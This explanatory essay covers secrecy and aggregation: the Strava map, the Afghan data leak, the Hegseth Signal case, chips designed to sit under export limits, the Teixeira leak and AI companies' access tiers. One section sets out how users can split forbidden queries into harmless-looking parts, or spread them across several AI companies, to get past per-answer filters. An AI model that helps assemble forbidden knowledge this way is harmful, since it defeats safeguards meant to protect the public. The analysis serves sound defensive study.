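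The physicists knew that a bomb was possible, which gave them an advantage over the scientists who built the first bombs. Someone who knows that a problem has a solution can keep going after several failures. The government gave away a similar fact in the Progressive case when its court statements suggested that Morland was right.

The laboratory gave all three physicists high-level clearances at the start, because anything they worked out would be born classified. When the Energy Department later released the project's reports, its reviewers removed the list of public books and papers that the team had used. Anyone can read these publications, but the list would show a reader which ones matter. The list is a good example of the value a compiler can add to public information, and withholding it was probably a better use of secrecy than trying to withdraw the books.

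### A fitness map and a list of names

Collections can also be dangerous when no expert has compiled them. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of more than a billion of its users' runs, rides and other activities, without names. In January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that the map showed the outlines of military bases in places such as Syria and Afghanistan, where hardly anyone except foreign soldiers used the app. One soldier's jog reveals little, but hundreds of jogs along the same fence show where the fence is and which paths people use. That August, the Pentagon banned its staff from using location features on their devices in operational areas.

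In February 2022 a British defence official emailed out a spreadsheet that he thought had about 150 rows. It held details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. The government discovered the leak in August 2023, when part of the data appeared on Facebook. A court order kept the leak secret until July 2025.

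The two cases involve different kinds of aggregation. Strava's map revealed something that no single run contained, which is the situation section 1.7(e) describes. In the Afghan file, each row could already endanger one family. Combining the rows multiplied the number of people at risk and saved an enemy the work of finding them, without necessarily revealing a hidden pattern. The American compilation rule doesn't fit such a file because it requires a new association or relationship.

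*Classification of Compilations of Information* considers a different rule for such cases. Under this rule, if disclosing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage and disclosing a Secret item does 100, a file of 100 different Confidential items should be Secret. This makes sense in theory, but someone with only a Confidential clearance could collect two files of 60 items each and hold a Secret collection without opening a Secret document.

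The damage also may not grow in proportion to the number of names. A review for the British government concluded in 2025 that being on the Afghan list was unlikely, by itself, to make someone a target, partly because the Taliban had other sources of information. If that is right, the total danger was much smaller than one would expect from the number of names.

### How small leaks accumulate

AI models raise the same problem, because someone can split harmful work into parts that look harmless. Bits measure how much information leaks this way. An answer that rules out half of the remaining, equally likely possibilities provides one bit, so ten such answers are enough to narrow 1,024 possibilities to one.

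Suppose a filter lets an answer through only if it reveals at most e bits about a forbidden fact. If the answers are independent of each other once the fact is known, k answers can reveal at most:

k × e

A cap of 0.5 bits per answer permits up to 10 bits over 20 answers. A patient user can still find the whole secret even if a filter keeps every answer within the cap.

If the answers depend on each other, the total can be even higher. Suppose the secret is a yes or a no. One answer reveals the result of a coin toss, and another reveals whether that result matches the secret, with heads counting as "yes" and tails as "no". Each answer alone reveals nothing about the secret, but together they reveal it, so one bit gets out even though the cap was zero.

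Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, prove a general version of this limit. The total leakage is at most k × e plus a term for the dependence between answers. They count only the confidence a user gains in forbidden answers, since confidence in a harmless wrong answer is no threat. They weight this gain by the user's final confidence. For example, going from 10 to 90 percent certainty counts as about 2.9 bits, while going from 0.1 to 0.9 percent counts as only 0.03.

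They also analyse a defence that sometimes gives the model's real answer and sometimes gives an empty one. The chance of a real answer is the cap divided by the most that any answer could leak. If an answer could leak 2 bits at worst and the company wants to keep the total leakage to 0.5 bits, the defence works out as follows, assuming independent answers:

| Answers a user may request | Cap per answer | Chance of a real answer |
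|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 bits | 25% |
| 5 | 0.1 bits | 5% |
| 20 | 0.025 bits | 1.25% |
| 100 | 0.005 bits | 0.25% |

A user allowed 20 questions would get a real answer about once in every 80 attempts. The defence treats honest users the same way, so the model would be nearly useless to them wherever the company applied it, and no company would sell such a product. Glukhov and colleagues show that other defences with the same kind of guarantee also face a trade-off between safety and usefulness, which is mildest when honest users want knowledge that has little to do with the forbidden fact. A strict limit on virology would barely affect a baker but could greatly hinder a vaccine researcher.

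This result is a worst case. Most people who ask 20 questions aren't aiming all of them at one secret, and the answers often overlap or include things the user already knew. Bits also measure knowledge, which isn't the same as the ability to do harm. The physicists, for example, never built their bomb. But the calculation does show that, contrary to a common assumption, a system can be unsafe even if each of its answers is safe.

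### Restricting pieces, collections or collectors

A government or company can restrict some of the pieces, restrict the collection or watch the person collecting.

Restricting pieces works well when deducing the secret requires nearly all of them. If any m out of n items would reveal it, the government has to withhold n − m + 1. When an adversary needs 490 of the 500 silo locations to see the pattern, withholding 11 is enough. When any 50 would do, the government has to withhold 451, and everyone with an ordinary use for those locations loses access to them. Officials who already have strong reasons to restrict too much will also tend to guess that m is small. The method fails if the pieces are already public, as many of Morland's were.

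Restricting only the collection lets people who need a few pieces still get them. This works best when one organisation holds all the data. Strava could have left remote areas off its map, and the British ministry could have given each official only the rows he needed. The restriction makes work harder for people with a legitimate use for the whole collection, such as a planner who has to compare every combat unit.

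If outsiders can gather the pieces themselves, this method only delays them. Warren thought the delay could matter a great deal with hydrogen bombs. When officials in the wartime bomb project considered releasing information, they used a rough standard for this, treating 15 person-years of work as a substantial effort. Search engines and AI models have presumably made compiling much less work since then, so the same restriction now causes a shorter delay.

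Monitoring the people who gather facts leaves both the individual facts and the full collection open to most people. A library can't easily do this, and few people would want it to, but an AI company can because every question passes through its computers. The company can judge a user's whole history instead of one request, but it then has to keep records of what its customers ask, which may include medical worries, business plans and unpublished research.

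Monitoring will also flag many innocent people. Suppose 100 of a company's million users are collecting information to do harm, and a monitor catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 90 dangerous users and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users are dangerous. If the company blocks them all, it shuts out thousands of people who were only curious. If it spends an hour investigating each one, the work would take about five people a year.

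Watching is probably still the best of the three methods for AI models, because honest and dangerous users often need the same pieces and a model can assemble any collection on request. Its weakness, which the trial judge noticed in the Army case, is that several people can each ask for a little. If a group spreads its questions evenly over five companies and each company permits 10 bits, the group can collect up to 50 bits while each company sees only a fifth of the questions.

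## The 2025 Signal messages and the chip export limits: working around a boundary

Spreading questions over several AI companies is a form of boundary gaming, which means arranging information, work or a product so that it falls on the convenient side of a line. In simpler forms, an official can move sensitive work to a less protected channel, or classify a document higher than its contents require because the marking is useful to him. A company can also design a product to fall just under a numerical limit.

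### Strike times on a private phone

On the evening of March 14, 2025, the head of US Central Command emailed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office details of the next day's air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. He used the Pentagon's Secret network and marked the email SECRET//NOFORN, which bars foreigners from seeing it. At 11:44 the next morning, about two hours before the strikes began, Hegseth used his personal phone to post launch and strike times to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The group had 19 members, including a journalist whom the National Security Advisor had added by mistake.

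The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, traced the post to the email. Both gave the same aircraft and times and included the sentence "We are currently clean on OPSEC" (operations security). A later email, sent an hour before the strikes, had slightly different times, so the post must have come from the first email.

The email was marked Secret at the top and bottom of the page but lacked the paragraph markings that the rules also require. Without them, every line counts as Secret. Central Command's classification guide also lists aircraft movements in operations as Secret, so the inspector general judged the classification correct.

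Hegseth declined an interview. In a written statement, he said he had taken "non-specific general details" that he judged either unclassified or safe to declassify. The inspector general accepted that he had the power to declassify them. The Secretary has the final say on classification in the department unless the President overrules him. But Pentagon rules require staff to mark material as declassified before they treat it as unclassified, and Hegseth's post had no such marking. A month later, a Central Command official told the inspectors that the information was still Secret and that, as far as the official knew, nobody had asked to declassify it.

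A classification level offers little protection against someone who can change it, because he can always say afterwards that he had changed it. The inspector general still found that Hegseth had broken the rules, because the Pentagon's rules on channels apply at every level. Staff may not send any nonpublic information over an unapproved app or use a personal phone for official business, even if the information is unclassified. Defense One (2025) pointed out that the report was not the "TOTAL exoneration" Hegseth's spokesman called it.

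No one has reported any harm from the message. The inspector general concluded that it put the pilots and the mission at risk, because the Houthis could have moved their people or prepared for the aircraft if they had seen it.

### Convenience or avoiding records

Federal law requires officials who do government business on a private account to forward a complete copy to an official one within 20 days. Signal deleted the group's messages after a week, a setting chosen by a member other than Hegseth. When the Pentagon took screenshots of Hegseth's phone on March 27, the messages giving the strike times had already been deleted, so the inspectors had to rely on the transcript in The Atlantic, the journalist's magazine. Pentagon lawyers argued that the screenshots met the 20-day deadline and blamed the timer and Hegseth's travel for the gaps. The inspector general still found a breach because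 the copy was incomplete.

There is good evidence that the group used Signal partly for convenience. The National Security Advisor told members that formal instructions were in their "high side inboxes", meaning their classified email, so they were using Signal alongside the secure system. Pentagon officials described other Signal groups in which Hegseth and his staff arranged meetings, handled press questions and reminded people to check their official email.

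But convenience isn't a permitted reason. Pentagon staff may use an unapproved app only if there is an emergency or critical mission need, official channels are unavailable, impractical or unreliable, and using the app serves the government's interest. Hegseth was at home in a temporary secure room with several secure ways to communicate, so he would have had trouble meeting the second condition.

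The same problem exists across the department. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reviewed seven earlier investigations. During the pandemic, staff used unauthorised video apps because their offices weren't ready for remote work. An Air Force unit in Romania that tracked supplies for Ukraine used personal phones partly because it lacked approved equipment. The Pentagon's technology office admits that its tools still don't fully meet commanders' need to exchange secure messages with allies. In September 2025, 22 of the 48 recommendations from those investigations were still open.

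The evidence that officials wanted to avoid records is weaker. In a 2021 case, four of a Pentagon technology director's eleven subordinates described a perception that his team used an unauthorised app to get around records rules and the Freedom of Information Act, but a perception among staff doesn't prove a motive. The Signal group's disappearing-message timer fits this explanation, but many people use such timers for security, and the National Security Advisor lengthened this one to four weeks the day after the strikes. The screenshots show that after The Atlantic's first article, another member, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, cut it to eight hours. He may have wanted to limit what remained on record, or just to shut down a group that everyone now knew was insecure.

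Convenience probably explains most of the department's use of unapproved apps, since much of it involved staff who lacked good tools and had nothing obvious to hide. The Houthi group may have used Signal for convenience or to avoid records, and the inspector general made no finding about which motive mattered. A better official app would attract people who want convenience, but people who want to avoid records would have no reason to switch to an app that archives their messages. The inspector general asked for a department-wide study of how often staff use unapproved apps, but the responsible office agreed only to a smaller one.

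### Raising a level for advantage

An official can also gain by restricting information too much. The White House order bans classifying information, or keeping it classified, to hide lawbreaking, embarrassment, inefficiency or administrative error, or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection.

The clearest documented example predates the order. In April 1947 an officer at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme, wrote in a memo that the commission should withhold any document about medical experiments on humans that might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits, and should classify such work Secret. Officials rarely put such a motive in writing. Most who wanted to hide a mistake would cite possible damage to national security, and an outsider would struggle to prove that they had another reason, so the ban probably works only against careless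 officials.

A Secret marking may also make a document more persuasive. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested this in three experiments about US foreign policy. In one, people gave more weight to secret information than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the other two, people rated government documents as better when the researchers presented them as secret. One experiment used two real policy papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries, according to the researchers' New York Times article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* People also tended to judge a decision as wiser when it was based on supposedly secret information.

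These results show the direction of the bias, but they are a poor guide to how much a marking would sway a minister who reads secret papers every day. The rule of thumb also has some basis. Sources and Methods (2013), a blog on intelligence analysis, notes the researchers' point that secret information is sometimes better. But it is a mistake to treat the marking as evidence of quality when an official may have added it out of caution or to win an argument.

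Secrecy doesn't always impress people. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found that survey respondents generally disliked secret talks between governments and were less tolerant when a government used secrecy to avoid criticism at home. So an official who classifies a memo to give it weight does best if readers don't suspect that motive, which they usually can't check.

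### Chips designed to fit under a limit

The US limits on exports of AI chips restrict the sale of a physical product whose specifications anyone may read, so they are not information classification. But they are a better test of what happens at a numerical threshold, because both the threshold and the products are public. Outsiders can't see how close a secret document came to the next classification level or whether anyone adjusted it to stay below.

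In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, restricted sales of advanced chips to China in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence if it met two tests. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), and its processing performance had to reach 4,800. To find the performance score, officials multiplied the number of operations a chip could do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI, did 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

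312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 also transferred data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both tests. Because the limits covered only chips that met both, Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100.

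Slower transfers matter most when thousands of chips work together to train a model, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the transfer test and added a test of performance density, the performance score divided by the area of the chip. Without a density test, a company could have split one powerful chip into several small ones that each scored below the limit. Chips below 4,800 could now need a licence too, depending on their score and density. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400, and had a density of about 2.9, just under a limit of 3.2.

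The H20 was much slower than the H100 at calculation, but it had faster memory. Fast memory is especially useful when a finished model generates answers, and the 2023 tests didn't measure memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 too, then relented that summer.

| Date of rule | What officials measured | Chip that fitted | How it fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
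| October 2022 | Processing performance and data transfer | A800 | Slower data transfer |
| October 2023 | Processing performance and density | H20 | Slower processing, but fast memory |
| January 2026 | Processing performance and memory speed | H200 | Already on sale |

### Where the chip rules stand

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* raised the performance limit for chip exports to China. Officials now consider applications case by case for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. They normally refuse a licence for anything more powerful. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't design a new one to fit the limits. An independent American laboratory must test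 samples from each shipment, and sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its US sales.

More Chinese buyers had licences for the H200 by July, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Both governments were scrutinising the trade.

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips could still rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for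 advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The Commerce Secretary thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely than normal to end up elsewhere. Companies with current or pending sales have 90 days to get the new licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

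### Lawful adaptation and evasion

Nvidia obeyed the rule when it sold the A800, which it had designed to stay within the government's published limit. Officials may have wanted a stricter result, but a company can only follow the rule as written. Such adaptation can even be what the government wants. If slower data transfer had made the chips much less useful for training large models, the 2022 limit would have worked while Nvidia kept its customers.

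Evasion means secretly breaking the rule, for example by declaring a false buyer or shipping chips through a third country. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that is right, the smuggled chips draw more power than the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026.

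Renting a chip abroad was harder to classify, because many such deals were lawful before November 2026 but gave Chinese companies the computing power that the export limits were supposed to deny them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) calls this circumvention, and the government dealt with it by changing the rule.

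Breaking a rule and lawfully adapting to it call for different remedies. Inspectors and prosecutors can reduce smuggling, but only a better rule can address a lawful chip like the A800. An official who treats lawful adaptation as cheating will look for culprits when he should be fixing the limit. Hegseth's case combined the two. He claimed to have declassified the strike times, which he had the power to do, but his use of Signal broke a rule.

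### What makes a line easy to game

A boundary is easy to get around if it depends on one or two measurements that can change without much effect on what the government cares about. Officials wanted to limit China's ability to build and run powerful AI. They couldn't measure that directly, so they measured processing and data transfer, and Nvidia reduced whichever mattered less.

A large jump in burden at the line also encourages gaming. Let B be what a company loses if its product falls above the line, and c what it loses for each percentage point of performance it removes. The company will redesign any product that is above the line by less than:

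B/c percentage points

If, to use invented figures, a refused licence costs the company $400 million in sales and each point of performance is worth $20 million, the company will reduce the performance of any product up to 20 points over the limit. If the burden instead rose by $10 million for each point over the limit, removing a point would save $10 million but cost $20 million, so the company would leave the product alone. The same reasoning explains why a supplier might refuse a single drawing marked CUI when accepting it would mean paying for a certificate.

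Working around a rule is more profitable when officials are slow to revise it. The A800 was on sale for about a year before officials changed the tests, and the H20 for more than a year before they first required a licence. For four years after the first rule, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad. A company that can make a new chip in six months and sell it for a year has good reason to try again.

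### What each repair costs

Officials can measure more properties of a chip, so that a company has to give up more to stay under the limits. But a broader test also catches products that nobody meant to restrict. The October 2023 limits covered Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, and the company had to make a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers.

They can also use a vaguer standard, such as "significant" computing power. Nobody can design a product to fall just below a limit they don't know. This is also an argument for keeping a threshold secret, as the US government does for AI models. But honest companies don't know the limit either, and cautious ones will turn down lawful business. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled after the November rule, but that total includes some business the government wanted to stop and doesn't show how much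 was harmless.

Case-by-case review removes the sudden change in treatment at the threshold, since a product just below it still needs approval. But it also exposes officials to more pressure and gives them more discretion, so they can favour a company more easily than they could under a published threshold. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the export office had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

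Faster revision gives companies less time to profit from a gap, but it also hurts companies that followed the old rule. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion when the government restricted the H20, a chip it had designed to comply. The government issued both 2026 rules without asking for public comment, which saved months but kept companies from pointing out mistakes in advance. Frequent changes also confuse people about which rules still apply. In May 2026 the export office had to confirm in new guidance that its 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China was still in force, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. Companies had begun to doubt it after the government stopped enforcing a different chip rule a year earlier.

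## The Teixeira leak: what vetting people does not prevent

Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared US secrets in online chat groups for more than a year before the FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. The government had investigated him and given him a Top Secret clearance, so he didn't have to bypass access controls.

### A technician with an analyst's access

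Teixeira enlisted in 2019 and worked at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod, where part of the 102nd Intelligence Wing analysed intelligence for the Air Force. He instead helped keep the computer networks running, often on the night shift. Someone who repairs a Top Secret network may see what is on it, so he needed a Top Secret clearance.

He also had an account on JWICS, the network that US intelligence agencies use for Top Secret material. With it he could search for reports on the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with his work. Under the rules, he had no need to know what was in them, but the network let cleared users open a great deal of material they had no need to know.

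In early 2022, Teixeira began typing out what he had read and posting it for fellow gamers on Discord, a chat platform. Around January 2023, he switched to posting photographs of printed documents. The Air Force inspector general later found that nobody monitored what the unit printed and that night-shift staff could be alone for hours.

### What his supervisors saw

Teixeira kept his access to classified material after each of three incidents. In September 2022, colleagues saw him take notes on classified material and put them in his pocket, and he was told to stop. In October, he asked such specific questions at an intelligence briefing that his superiors ordered him to stop digging into intelligence. In late January 2023, another superior saw him reading intelligence again.

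The unit itself had encouraged technicians to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. A technician who read intelligence reports could therefore look keen rather than suspicious.

Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that investigators found people in the unit knew Teixeira was seeking out intelligence and failed to act properly, but found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was disclosing it. A few colleagues deliberately kept the full story from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general thought the disclosures would probably have ended several months earlier if one of them had come forward, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*.

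The same government can be too strict with documents and too lenient with people because the incentives differ. Officials who mark documents face almost no consequences for being too cautious, but a supervisor who reports a colleague may wreck the career of someone he works with every night, over behavior that usually turns out to be curiosity.

The unit also lacked information that the government already had. Teixeira's high school had suspended him in 2018 after classmates heard him talk about guns and make racial threats. The unit was not given the results of his background investigation, which the inspector general listed as a contributing cause. Another contributing cause was that people treated access to a classified system as if it gave them a need to know everything on it.

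The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It also took the wing's intelligence group off its mission, which other Air Force units took over.

### How investigators found him

The government noticed the leak only after the documents had spread. A member of Teixeira's chat group copied some of them to another group, and by early April 2023 they had reached Telegram and Twitter. The New York Times reported the leak on April 6. That day, Teixeira used his work computer to search classified reports for the word "leak".

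The FBI interviewed a member of the chat group, obtained Teixeira's name and address from Discord's billing records, and arrested him on April 13. Government logs had shown for weeks that he had opened one of the leaked documents, but nobody had used them as a warning. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

### Sharing after September 2001

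Wide access was a deliberate policy. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one future September 11 hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't put them on a watch list until August 2001. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that agencies should replace their culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share". Need to know depends on somebody being able to tell in advance who will need a piece of information, which is very hard when nobody yet understands the threat.

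Agencies put more of their reports on shared networks. The State Department, for example, made diplomatic cables available on the military's Secret network. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports and gave them to the website WikiLeaks in 2010. Three years later Edward Snowden, a contractor who had administered computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of its secrets.

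Manning and Snowden said they wanted to expose wrongdoing, while Teixeira seems mainly to have wanted to impress his friends. It is hard to design a background check that would pick out all three. Routine monitoring didn't catch them either. Manning confided in a hacker who told the authorities, Snowden named himself, and Teixeira's documents ended up in the news.

These cases don't prove that sharing was a mistake. Poor sharing may have contributed to an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, and a strict return to "need to know" would bring back some of that danger.

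### How many people have access

The latest official count for the whole government appears to date from October 1, 2019. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), counted 4,243,937 people eligible for classified information. Of these, 2,949,756 had access, including about 1.25 million at the Top Secret level.

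The Pentagon alone had about 5.5 million people eligible for access to classified information in early fiscal 2026, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Only 2.2 to 2.4 million of them had access. The larger figure includes people who have left their jobs but remain eligible, so the number with access is a better guide to the risk of leaks.

All of these figures are unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population at seven agencies and found 14 inaccurate and 10 incomplete.

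### The arithmetic of scale

Let p be the chance that one person commits a serious leak in a year, and n the number of people with access. If people act independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 1 in 100,000. This rate is invented for illustration, since nobody knows the real one.

| People with access | Expected leaks a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
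|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A group of 200 would have a serious leak about once in 500 years, while a group of a million would have ten a year. Far fewer than that have become public, so the invented rate is probably too high, unless most leaks stay hidden. But even at a rate of 1 in a million per person per year, a million people would have a 63 percent chance of at least one leak each year and would almost certainly have one within a decade.

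People don't act independently, because one leaker may inspire another and a careless unit may let several go unnoticed. This dependence changes the chance of at least one leak but not the expected number of leaks.

Better vetting is still worthwhile. If it halved the rate in the table, there would be an average of five leaks a year among a million people instead of ten. But the chance of at least one leak would still be 99.3 percent, so an organisation of this size has to plan for leaks. It can limit how much one person can take, for example by letting each account open only a tenth of the documents, though an analyst might then miss a connection between two reports. The formula applies to any large group of vetted people, including the users whom AI companies verify.

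### What continuous vetting can detect

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people at fixed intervals. In 2017 the intervals were about six years for Top Secret and ten for Secret, according to Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*. Someone could run up large debts or commit a crime soon after one investigation, and officials might not learn of it until the next.

Continuous vetting replaces the long gaps between reinvestigations with automated checks of records such as arrests and debts, and with information from the person's agency. A match produces an alert, which a reviewer assesses and may pass to an investigator. At the end of June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. DCSA (2026) had already announced the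 change for contractors, who now update a questionnaire every five years.

The programme does find things officials didn't know. Jones reports that in early fiscal 2026 it produced about 1.13 new alerts needing review per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. Most alerts are minor. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter and rated 92 percent of them low-risk and 2 percent high-risk (Jamison 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). These counts don't show how many leaks the programme has prevented.

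By mid-2026, continuous vetting covered 78 percent of the vetted federal workforce, including people in public trust jobs without clearances, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council, which runs the vetting reform, rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

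Continuous vetting probably wouldn't have caught Teixeira. It checks records such as debts and arrests, which wouldn't show that he was reading too many intelligence reports, and he shared the reports in private chat groups. His supervisors' notes might have raised an alert, but only if someone had sent them to security officials. Software that flags unusual searches and printing would have been more likely to catch him.

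An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) covers an inspector general's findings. The Department of Homeland Security denied that the employees had worked for years without appropriate vetting.

### The people kept waiting

According to the council's figures, the average Top Secret case took 148 days from start to finish in early 2026, against a target of 75, and the average Secret case took 85, against a target of 40. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs reported in September that contractors waited an average of 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret when DCSA counted every case. GAO found that the official times for 2020 to 2024 were understated because DCSA had wrongly excluded additional slow cases.

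About 80 percent of people going through vetting of any kind start work after a quick preliminary check, before their full vetting is finished, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, though only about half of agencies supplied data.

The wait still keeps needed people out. CISA, the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If each waited 148 days and none could start early, the agency would lose about 100 person-years of work. If checks took 30 days longer, it would lose another 20.

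### What happens when officials tighten up

Officials who remember the last leak will tend to make vetting stricter, even where the unfilled posts do more harm.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for clearances and 10 of them would eventually leak. These numbers are also invented.

| | Looser check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Future leakers admitted | 7 | 5 |
| Trustworthy people rejected | 200 | 600 |

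The stricter check stops two more leakers but turns away 400 more trustworthy people. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for posts with access to the names of informants, but it isn't for most jobs.

Tightening vetting also strains the supply of investigators. In 2014 the government dropped USIS, the contractor that had carried out Snowden's last background check, after a cyberattack on the company and allegations that it had passed off unfinished checks as complete. Partly as a result, the backlog of investigations grew from about 190,000 that August to more than 700,000 by early 2018. When the government later worked through the backlog, approvals rose by 44 percent in a year and the number of people with clearances grew by 4.2 percent, which put more people in a position to leak.

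Continuous vetting now competes with new applicants in the same way. Between April and June 2026, DCSA's pending investigations of continuous vetting alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000. Processing times hadn't yet risen, but the council saw a risk that the growing caseload would lengthen them. Jamison reports that unresolved alerts have also kept some cleared contractors from moving to new posts.

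Tightening access by removing unneeded clearances can ease both problems, because it leaves fewer people to investigate and fewer who could leak. Agencies did this after Snowden's disclosures, though not necessarily because of them. The number of eligible people fell from 5.1 million to 4.5 million in the year to October 2014 through a "concerted effort" to check who still needed access, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015). The reduction in leaks was probably smaller than 12 percent, since two-fifths of the people eligible in 2013 did not actually have access. Someone who loses eligibility this way may also have to rejoin the queue for a clearance when a new job requires one.

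## Anthropic's and OpenAI's access tiers in 2026

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded access from small groups of users to programmes that individual security professionals can apply to. Anthropic aims to process applications for its lowest cybersecurity tier within two days. This is far shorter than the average wait for a Secret clearance, but the government also checks far more.

### From Project Glasswing to Mythos 5.2

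In April 2026, Anthropic gave 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to release to the public. It also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, so it wanted the owners of important software to fix the flaws in it before then.

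The scheme favoured organisations whose failure would hurt many people. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. By early June, Anthropic had added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A group of about 200 organisations still left out most of the people who defend computer systems and everyone who wanted the model for ordinary programming. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a filtered model that gave the programmers most of what they wanted, and gave Glasswing's members Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic reported that the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of attack tasks, but that test included no attempts to get round them. In a separate test, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak,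 a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial.

US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both versions from June 12 to July 1. In October it opened Mythos to applicants through three tiers. On November 9 it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as a single model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much to use as Mythos Preview did, so small teams can afford it more easily.

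### Anthropic's three cybersecurity tiers

The Cyber Verification Program began with a single tier, which covered only Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. All three current tiers include Mythos, and Anthropic said it would move Glasswing's members to the highest one. The table follows Anthropic's description of the programme.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
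|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| What they must prove | Identity, type of work, basic security controls | The same, plus a record of attack testing and stricter controls | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet |
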